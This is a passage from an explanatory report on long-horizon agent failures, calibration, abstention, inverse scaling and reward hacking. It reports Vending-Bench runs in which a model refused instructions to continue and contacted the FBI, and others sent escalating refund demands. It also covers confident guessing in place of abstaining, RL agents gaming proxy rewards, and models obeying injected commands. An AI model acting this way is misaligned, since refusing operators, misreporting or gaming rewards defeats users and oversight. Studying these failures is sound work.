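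Larger models were much better at avoiding duplicates, the part of the task that failed late. After step 173, the chance of a first duplicate error was 1.3% per step for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.05% for the 32-billion one. But the larger model's failures were spread less evenly across its runs. Of its 20 runs, five contained a mistake of any kind within 25 steps and six contained none at all, compared with a combined total of two for the smaller model. This hints that failure becomes more all-or-nothing in larger models, but the evidence comes from 20 runs per model and was not statistically significant after the study's strictest correction.

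### A year with a vending machine

Real work doesn't come with a correct answer for each step, and a mistake can go unnoticed for weeks. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents under these conditions by having them run a simulated vending machine business. An agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and has to order stock by email, fill the machine and set prices. Each run lasts up to 2,000 messages, which can cover more than 200 simulated days.

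Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. A person who tried the task once finished with $844. Sonnet's sales stopped after 102 days on average, 82% of the way through a run, while the much weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling after eight days on average. The more capable model therefore typically broke down later, but its worst run made no sales and ended with $476.

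The trouble often began with a small misunderstanding about a delivery date. The agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of the date given in a supplier's email, but failed because the goods were due later that day. It could have carried on by checking again later, but many agents never did.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly concluded that the business had failed and declared it closed. When the daily fee charges kept coming, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime, then answered every instruction to continue by saying that the business no longer existed. Claude 3.5 Haiku emailed a supplier every day to demand a refund for goods that had arrived, shortening its deadlines from 30 days to one second. OpenAI's o3-mini began describing its actions instead of using its tools, and did so for about 1,300 messages until the run ended.

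These breakdowns do not seem to result simply from a full memory. The agents saw only the most recent 30,000 tokens of their history. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its history reached that limit, and across models the two dates were only weakly correlated (0.17). In tests with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger memory did worse.

Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, has since made it harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in it. In a competitive version from August 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 and finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending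 competition* (2026). Competition lowers prices, so that figure is not comparable with the $63,000.

A final balance also can't show whether breakdowns have become rarer. An agent that sets poor prices all year can end with the same balance as one that does well until October and then stops restocking. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark in which agents run vending operations at several sites, makes a similar point about final outcomes and also examines how performance changes over time.

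### Do early signs give a warning?

The failed vending runs showed many signs of trouble, including repeated messages, angrier emails and long periods in which the agent did little except wait for the next day. Most of these signs appeared after the agent had misread its situation. They could help a supervisor stop a run before it wasted months of fees, but the original mistake, trying to restock a few hours too early, looked like ordinary work.

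An agent that shows such signs can also recover. In one run, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. It then inferred from the date on an old email that the goods had arrived, and began selling again. Backlund and Petersson described these patterns but did not test how well they predict the outcome of a run.

The evidence is better for repeated errors as a warning sign, at least in models that answer without reasoning, because the experiments with altered histories show that earlier errors cause later ones. To look for this in more realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in 48% of failures on simulated household tasks, 33% on online shopping and 20% on general research questions. An alarm that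 responded only to this pattern would have missed at least half of the failures in each set. The records include no successful runs, so they can't show how often the alarm would have gone off in those.

Rising token use is an uncertain sign of breakdown. An agent stuck in a loop uses more tokens, but in the puzzle experiments described earlier, reasoning models began to write less as they approached the point of collapse. In Serval's ledger, losing count had little effect on the rest of the line, so someone who spot-checked the sums would have had no reason to doubt the count beside them.

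How reliable a warning sign is also depends on how often runs fail. Suppose that loops appear early in 80% of runs that will break down and in 10% of those that will not. If 30% of an agent's runs break down, about three in four runs with early loops will fail. If a better agent breaks down in only 2% of runs, about one in seven will, so a supervisor who stopped every run with early loops would mostly interrupt healthy ones.

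## Do models know when they are near their limits?

An agent that recognised when a task was beyond its ability could stop or ask for help, and its supervisor would not have to watch for loops and repeated errors. Current models have some of this ability, since their confidence is usually a little higher on tasks they complete than on tasks they fail. But as tasks get harder, their confidence falls less than their success rate, so they tend to be most overconfident on the hardest tasks, where a warning would be most useful.

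### Four ways to obtain a confidence

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from its token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, for example, they can use the probability the model assigns to the option it picks. This method works poorly when the model reasons in writing before it answers. Once it has written that the answer must be C, the token "C" is almost certain to follow, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Users of many commercial models also can't see these probabilities.

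A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but the replies are coarse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. In one test, 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, as were 61% of those from reasoning models. Stated percentages can also disagree with token probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement between the two tends to increase with model size in models that have had only pre-training, but not in models trained to follow instructions.

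Researchers can also ask the same question several times and treat the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. Finally, they can ask the model to predict whether it will succeed before it starts a task. Accurate predictions are especially useful for agents because they could prevent hours of wasted or harmful work.

### Scoring it

To measure calibration error, researchers group tasks by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by group size. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better.

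Here are three imaginary agents that each solve 70 of 100 tasks:

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Failures among the 50 least confident tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 15 of 30 |
| 90% on half the tasks and 50% on the rest, both accurate | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 25 of 30 |
| 95% on every success and 30% on every failure | 0.125 | 1 | 0.03 | 30 of 30 |

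The first agent is perfectly calibrated but flags no failures. A user with time to check 50 results would have to pick them at random and would find half the failures on average. The third agent has the largest calibration error, but its user would find every failure.

Calibration error can also shrink without any gain in self-knowledge. A model that always reports 90% confidence is off by 40 points if it succeeds on half its tasks, but by only 5 points once it succeeds on 85%.

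### From good calibration to plausible wrong answers

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that T5, a leading model of the time, was poorly calibrated on factual questions. But in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, provided the questions were in the right format.

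For open-ended questions, Kadavath and colleagues had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. Larger models gave better estimates. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would know the answer before proposing one. The predicted probabilities rose appropriately when the prompt included a relevant document or a hint, but they were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

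Further training can worsen a model's calibration. OpenAI's graphs show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training but less so after reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for preferred responses.

In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared older and newer models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The older models often avoided questions they could not answer. The newer ones, which were larger and had more training in following instructions, avoided far fewer questions and gave many more plausible but wrong answers. They were also more accurate, but when they failed, users were less likely to see a sign of it. All of these models are now several generations old.

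### Abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions to see whether they would decline to answer. Some questions rested on a false premise or had no known answer. Others left out something essential, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it. Results ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical questions.

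Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well, but training in reasoning made abstention worse. When they should have abstained, two reasoning models did so 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they came from. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but their answers do not state this. A model may therefore have information that the user needs but that its answer leaves out.

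These results are limited because an unanswerable question is different from one that is too hard. A model could be good at spotting missing information and still misjudge its own ability. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and the comparison of reasoning models with their ordinary versions covers only two pairs.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests reward guessing when unsure. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore averages 0.2 points by guessing and none by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, so on those nine a model that guesses when unsure would on average outscore one that knows the same things but abstains.

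A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive to guess. If a model is right with probability p, a correct answer earns one point and a mistake loses c points, its expected score is p − (1 − p)c from answering and zero from abstaining.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Mistake costs 1 point | Mistake costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
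| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above a chosen threshold t. The penalty is one point for a threshold of 50%, three for 75% and nine for 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so a model that maximises its score will answer every question, however far beyond its ability.

Kalai and colleagues also show that pre-training naturally produces some false statements. A model can't infer a person's birthday from a general pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pre-training. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" in such cases, but right-or-wrong grading discourages this.

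Findings by Kirichenko and colleagues fit this account. They tested Tülu 3, a family of open models, after each stage of its training, and abstention got worse after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. But Kalai and colleagues' argument explains guessing better than overconfidence. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading ignores stated confidence, so it doesn't directly reward a model for reporting 80% when its chance of being right is 40%.

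### Better calibration, uneven discrimination

The broadest recent evidence comes from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, who tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps, at three levels of difficulty. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and passes if the airline's database ends up in the right state. The researchers kept 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the rest.

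Each agent attempted every task five times. Once it had finished, the researchers asked it to rate its confidence in its result from 0 to 100. It could see the full record of its work, and they told it in the prompt to consider any errors it had encountered. They chose this method because ordinary users of commercial models can use it too.

Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, especially Anthropic's. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident. On τ-bench, however, the calibration graphs still show severe overconfidence in every agent, with modest improvement only in the newer Claude models.

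Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, though from a very low base. It did not generally improve on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. If an agent's confidence is informative, its success rate should rise when it skips the tasks it is least sure of. On τ-bench, skipping those tasks helped most models no more than skipping tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gained, and only modestly. On GAIA, most models gained something.

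The models' confidence scores were somewhat less useful on GAIA's harder levels, where failures were more common. Both calibration and discrimination got modestly worse, although models varied considerably.

Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers have deliberately trained models to be better calibrated, but could not confirm it. Rising success rates may also have helped, since a model that is always highly confident becomes better calibrated simply by failing less. The team's online summary, Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, suggests that developers have not yet made discrimination and consistency explicit goals.

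The study also measured how consistent a model's results were across five runs of the same task. Each task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if all five runs have the same outcome, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if they split three to two. Average scores stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In ShellBench, described earlier, the stronger models were more likely to repeat a success. That measure rises with the success rate, so the two findings can both be true.

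Most agents coped well when the researchers gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning hurt performance more, and several models lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer of the airline's rules, although they still made mistakes with charges and refunds.

The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, and the 26 airline tasks provide few failures for estimating how well confidence separates successes from failures. Measured overconfidence also depends on the quality of the grading. Agents looked more overconfident when the researchers put the 24 faulty tasks back, partly because the answer key marked some correct work as wrong. Because the agents gave their confidence only at the end, the results can't show whether they could have predicted a failure before starting.

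### Forecasts by agents

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. More capable models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family, where they were both better at it and less overconfident.

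In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline each of nine programming contracts in a row. They earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. The researchers chose the contracts so that a model could complete half of them. Even after repeated failures, every model still predicted success more than half the time. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 nevertheless began to make money, mainly because they declined more contracts overall. They became only slightly better at choosing which ones to accept.

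Barkan and colleagues also asked the models for a new forecast after every action in a longer software task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. At first, their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which made the forecasts more informative. It then rose slowly on the tasks they failed as well, and the forecasts lost that early gain. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident.

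*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 100 harder software tasks. A second copy of the same model made each forecast, first seeing only the task and the existing code, and later reviewing the finished change.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted success after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
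| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Seeing the finished work did not help the models spot failures, and may have made them worse at it. The differences between the last two columns are not statistically significant, but they point in the same direction for all three models. In one case, the first forecast was 45% because the solution depended on a detail that the model could not look up. The reviewing copy raised the forecast to 82% after seeing a tidy-looking change, which turned out to be wrong.

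The reviewing copies often became less confident partway through a run. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. Confidence fell by about as much on runs that went on to succeed, so the drop doesn't show that the model had noticed trouble. A supervisor who stopped work whenever confidence dropped would have stopped runs that were going to succeed as well as runs that were going to fail.

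It also conflicts with the rising confidence that Barkan and colleagues saw in Claude models. The two studies used different models and tasks, and they asked different questions. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent about its own progress, while Kaddour and colleagues gave the record of the run to another copy of the model and told it to look for signs of confusion. Whether confidence rises or falls during a run may therefore depend heavily on which copy of the model gives the estimate and how the question is worded.

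Predicting which tasks are hard may be easier than noticing that a particular attempt is going wrong. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measured the two abilities separately in small Qwen2.5 agents doing simulated household tasks. Before any special training, the agents' confidence distinguished easy tasks from hard ones with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88. Confidence distinguished successful from failed runs of the same task with an AUROC of 0.40 to 0.66. Counting the steps taken so far worked better, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.75.

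More capable models are not reliably better at telling their successes from their failures. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared four Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion to 397 billion parameters. The largest succeeded on 41% of agent tasks and the smallest on 12%, but their stated confidence separated successes from failures about equally well. Capability may affect overconfidence more. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of agents on command-line tasks, the large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the small Qwen3.5-9B by 38.

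### Confident errors that repeat

Models sometimes make mistakes without having any reason to be uncertain. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, studied documents that give a familiar word a special meaning. One contract defines "Trademarks" as only the names on an attached list, and another clause requires a distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model that sees only the reporting clause may wrongly conclude that the distributor must report use of a similar name that isn't on the list.

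Some current models have little trouble with such definitions when they can see them. On a separate set of 1,244 questions in which the prompt redefined a word, GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so only 63% of the time. Wu and Xiao then wrote questions about invented businesses and withheld the definitions. GPT-6 Astra got 37% wrong when a common word had a special meaning, 13% when the word was invented, and 4% when a word kept its usual meaning. Unlike an invented word, a common word with a special meaning gives no clue that a definition is missing.

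Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek V4 Flash each question ten more times to see whether agreement between samples would reveal its errors. For 41% of its original errors, all ten answers repeated the same mistake. On the redefined common words, agreement between samples separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.56. Stated confidence scored 0.46, slightly worse than chance (0.5). Asking another model would not have helped much either, because DeepSeek V4 Flash also got 78% of the questions GPT-6 Astra missed wrong.

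Jev, a model that reports a confidence score with each answer, was much better at identifying its own errors on real contracts when it was given the missing definition. The AUROC of its confidence scores rose from 0.64 without a definition to 0.87 with one written from the source. The definition also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so better self-knowledge does not explain all of the improvement.

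Wu and Xiao did not test the GPT models' confidence, so these figures may not apply to the strongest systems. Another limitation is that AI models drafted the answer keys. When two other models checked 20 questions of each type, both supported the key on 18 of the invented-business questions but only 13 of the contract questions. The invented-business result is therefore the firmest, and it shows that a model can be far outside its knowledge on a question that looks ordinary both to the model and to anyone who hasn't read the whole document.

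### Does confidence fall before accuracy?

Models' confidence usually starts to fall as tasks get harder, but it falls too little. By the time it is low enough to alarm a user, their success rate has already fallen further.

Michael and colleagues measured this most directly. They asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables gave the true probabilities. With a margin of 20 years, the models' average confidence was 80.5% and the guesses had a 92% chance of being right. With a margin of one year, confidence was 34.2% but the true chance was 9.6%. If confidence rose in a straight line between those two points, it would reach 50% when the true chance was about 38%.

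Some of this would happen even if models had no bias towards optimism. If confidence is a noisy measure of the chance of success, it stays closer to its average than the success rate does, so it is too low on easy tasks and too high on hard ones. People's confidence follows the same pattern.

Reasoning models did much better on this test. For every 10-point drop in the best achievable chance of success, their confidence fell by roughly eight points, compared with about three for ordinary chat models. But the difficulty came from chance, so a model that knows the life tables can calculate the odds. Judging whether it can fix unfamiliar software is a different problem, and reasoning models were no better at that in Barkan and colleagues' experiments.

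Studies of other tasks also find that models' confidence falls less than their accuracy as tasks get harder. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which tested 12 models, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was about 20 percentage points on a standard set of tasks and 42 on a hard set. In *Blind Spots*, every model lowered its forecasts on a harder benchmark, but by two or three points less than its success rate fell. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that the older models Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 reported almost the same confidence whatever the difficulty.

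Models are sometimes underconfident, as Claude Opus 4.7 was on GAIA. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts late in its software runs also fell below its actual success rate. But they fell for good and bad runs alike, which shows that a model can become less confident without getting any better at recognizing when it is near its limits.

These averages also hide how confidence varies from task to task. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had models rate the difficulty of questions from a graduate economics exam. The models could pick out the hardest questions, but their ratings of the rest barely tracked their own success. When the researchers then added misleading information to the questions, it hurt the models' performance most on those they had rated as easy.

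## Do new kinds of failure appear suddenly as models improve?

New kinds of failure sometimes appear suddenly. In simulations, agents have switched from doing a job properly to gaming the measure of success once they passed a certain size. On some language tasks, accuracy fell as models grew and then recovered in still larger ones. How much warning users get depends partly on whether a new failure occurs in every run or only in some.

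### Gaming the reward

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. Developers often can't measure what they want (the true reward), so they use a proxy that is easier to measure. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats the proxy's purpose.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes in four simulated settings: controlling traffic, setting COVID-19 restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing an Atari game. They designed nine flawed proxies for the true reward. With five of these proxies, larger agents earned less true reward than smaller ones, and in four of those five the drop was abrupt, occurring at a certain size.

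In one traffic simulation, cars had to merge onto a highway from a ramp. The true reward favoured short commutes, but the proxy reward favoured high average speed. Smaller agents learned to merge, which slowed highway traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp so that highway traffic could flow freely. Pan and colleagues could clearly classify 23 agents, and they judged seven of them problematic.

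A made-up example shows why the proxy rewards this. Suppose there are 19 cars on a one-kilometre stretch of highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it waits on the ramp for ten minutes, the other 19 travel at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds. Waiting raises the average speed from 20 to 23.75 metres per second, but it also lengthens the average journey from 50 to 68 seconds.

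A sudden change in behaviour doesn't require a sudden change in ability. In this imaginary series of agents, each one picks whichever strategy earns the higher proxy score:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score for doing the job | 70 | 72 | 74 | 76 |
| Proxy score for the exploit | 40 | 55 | 70 | 85 |
| Strategy chosen | Job | Job | Job | Exploit |
| True reward | 70 | 72 | 74 | 20 |

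Skill at the exploit grows steadily, but anyone who tracked only the true reward of the first three agents would have expected the fourth to score 76.

With four of the nine flawed proxies, larger agents did not lose true reward. With a fifth, in the diabetes simulation, true reward fell but without a sharp transition. Larger agents there lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive. One of the four abrupt cases is debatable. In the pandemic simulation, larger agents imposed restrictions before hospitals showed signs of strain, which kept both infections and restrictions low on average. This counts as a failure only because the true reward included a political penalty for acting early.

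Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a small, trusted agent. On the merging task, three versions of this detector had AUROCs of 0.53, 0.55 and 0.71. Each version scored below 0.6 on at least one of the five tasks.

These agents were small networks trained for one narrow job, so their thresholds may not carry over to language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a more gradual process. Early in training, a higher proxy reward goes with better work. Later, the model produces outputs unlike those the proxy was designed to judge, and the score comes to depend mostly on superficial features. According to the survey, this rarely looks like a total collapse, because the model learns to look good under evaluation. But users see only the released versions, so a change that was gradual in training can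 still seem sudden to them.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Language models can also get worse at a task simply by getting better at predicting text. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report the results of a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. It drew 99 entries, and 11 won prizes. The tasks were easy for people, who agreed with the answer key at least 98% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes:

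- Memorised text can override instructions. When the prompt asked for a version of "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" that ended in "heavy", larger models were more likely to write "fonder".
- Models learn to imitate human mistakes in their training data, such as common logical fallacies.
- An easier task can displace the real one. Asked what a beagle is *not* a type of, larger models tended to choose "dog".
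- Correct examples can mislead. If every good bet in the examples happened to win, larger models learned to judge a bet by its outcome instead of its odds.

On one logic task, accuracy in most model families fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero as the models grew. However, the correct answer to every question was "yes", so a model could go from a perfect score to zero just by shifting from favouring "yes" to favouring "no". The small models' high scores probably didn't reflect sound logic.

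A better example of a new failure comes from a task on prompt injection, where the text a model is asked to process contains an instruction. The model had to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands in them. The smallest models couldn't do the basic task. Performance improved as training increased to about 10²¹ operations, then got worse as larger models began to obey the commands. The failure came from the ability to follow instructions, which developers wanted, and nothing in the earlier improvement suggested it would happen.

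Many of the declines reversed in larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on the same 11 tasks. The largest was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, and improved throughout on one. They suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the distracting one, medium-sized models can do only the distracting one, and large models can ignore it. Adding one worked example to the prompt stopped the overall decline in performance on the four tasks where it had kept falling. On several tasks, though, the largest model still did no better than the smallest.

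One of those four tasks redefined familiar words and symbols. GPT-6 Astra's 99.8% score in Wu and Xiao's tests, described earlier, appears to come from the same 1,244 questions. So at least some of these failures disappear in later models, but people using the models in between still encounter them.

Larger models still do worse on some questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that small models beat large ones on 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems. On those 115, small models averaged 66% accuracy and large models 42%. The researchers picked these problems because small models did better on them, so the gap would probably shrink in a fresh test.

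The practical importance of these findings is uncertain. The contest awarded none of its larger prizes, partly because the entries did not convincingly show serious consequences in real use.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Models have also improved by reasoning at greater length, but this causes its own failures. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) added distracting information to trivial questions. A prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add several irrelevant statements about probability, and then ask how many fruits there are.

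Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1 got about 70% right in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. Longer reasoning may not have caused R1's drop, because a model may write more when it is already likely to get the answer wrong. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves, R1's accuracy no longer fell, but Claude Opus 4's still did.

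The kind of mistake varied. OpenAI's o3 mostly resisted the distractions but did badly on trivial questions that resembled famous paradoxes. In another test, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Giving it examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this.

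Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which reasoning would hurt, so their results don't show how common the problem is. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned.

More recent work suggests that extra reasoning often does some harm. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) repeatedly sampled answers from six models at different points in their reasoning. On average, final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below its peak. Part of this gap may be due to chance, since the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), extra reasoning began to hurt at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. A model that reasons at length about everything could therefore become more accurate on hard problems but somewhat less accurate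 on easy ones, where users are least likely to expect mistakes.

### Are failures systematic or random?

A new failure is easier to discover if it comes and goes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models tend to fail in the same way every time or differently from run to run. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between runs. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and approaches 1 if its mistakes are almost entirely random.

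Coding tasks give the measure a simple meaning. Suppose a program must pass a set of automatic tests, and an agent's code passes a particular test in a share p of its runs. The error is 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² is bias and p(1 − p) is variance, so the error-incoherence for that test is p. Over many tests, it is the chance that a second run will pass a test that the first run failed. Here it is for three imaginary agents:

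| Agent | Tests passed | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the same fifth of the tests in every run | 80% | 0 |
| Has an 80% chance of passing each test | 80% | 0.8 |
| Has a 99% chance of passing each test | 99% | 0.99 |

The third agent is the most reliable and also has the highest error-incoherence, because the measure depends on the kind of errors an agent makes, not how many it makes.

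Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software problems, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would object to being switched off. Each model attempted each task about 30 times.

In all these tasks, error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much more variable. By contrast, telling a model to reason for longer improved accuracy and, except in Claude Sonnet 4, slightly reduced error-incoherence.

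Model size had mixed effects. On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors on easy questions were more systematic than those of smaller models. Their errors on the hardest questions were as random as those of smaller models or slightly more so, though this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but in Llama 3 models, errors on the hardest questions did not become more random with size.

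Hägele and colleagues also trained very small models, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so more of the remaining error was random. They also cite an older survey of 15 people, in which one group rated the intelligence of animals, people, organisations and AI models, and another group rated their coherence. Those rated more intelligent tended to be rated less coherent. The survey is weak evidence about AI because it records only impressions.

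### Objections to *The Hot Mess of AI*

The paper concludes that advanced AI may be more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, disputes this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He objects that "incoherence" suggests muddled thinking, although a system that almost never errs can score high on the technical measure. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments, errors became less random or stayed equally random as models got larger, and that none of the results justify predictions about superintelligence.

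In comments on the post, one of the paper's authors agreed that the word was confusing and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Another author, Sohl-Dickstein, apologised for sloppy wording in the accompanying blog post but defended the paper, arguing that the relationship with size is complex while the one with task length is extremely robust. The authors' online summary now calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

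*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that longer attempts vary more, but suggests that this could come from the questions instead of the models. A short argument might plausibly support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long argument could support any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more regardless of the model. A third post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the measure combines problems with different causes and fixes.

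The objections about superintelligence matter less for the narrower question of whether repeating a task will expose a model's errors, which is close to what error-incoherence measures. The more serious limitation is that the models date from 2025 or earlier. Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models are often less consistent, which is another sign that size has no simple effect.

### What repeating a task can reveal

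If a model gets a question wrong in half of its runs, five runs will give conflicting answers about 94% of the time. But a model that makes the same mistake in every run will give the same wrong answer however often the question is repeated, and a user may take that consistency as confirmation.

On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes would recur if the questions were asked again. Combining answers has a similar effect. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers while bias stayed the same. A system that reports the average or majority of many internal attempts therefore removes most of the errors that repeating the question could have exposed, but keeps the errors that recur each time.

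Errors may be more variable on long agent tasks, but these tasks are harder to repeat because an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't always try again. A developer can rerun such tasks in a simulation before release, but a user often has only one attempt.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Users can also ask a second model to check the first, but as with voting, this helps only if the two make different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how much more similar models' answers were than their accuracy alone would produce. More capable models gave more similar answers by this measure. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions did not seem to explain it.

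*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used a simpler measure, how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. Two models that picked wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher between more accurate models, and between models that shared a developer or a basic design.

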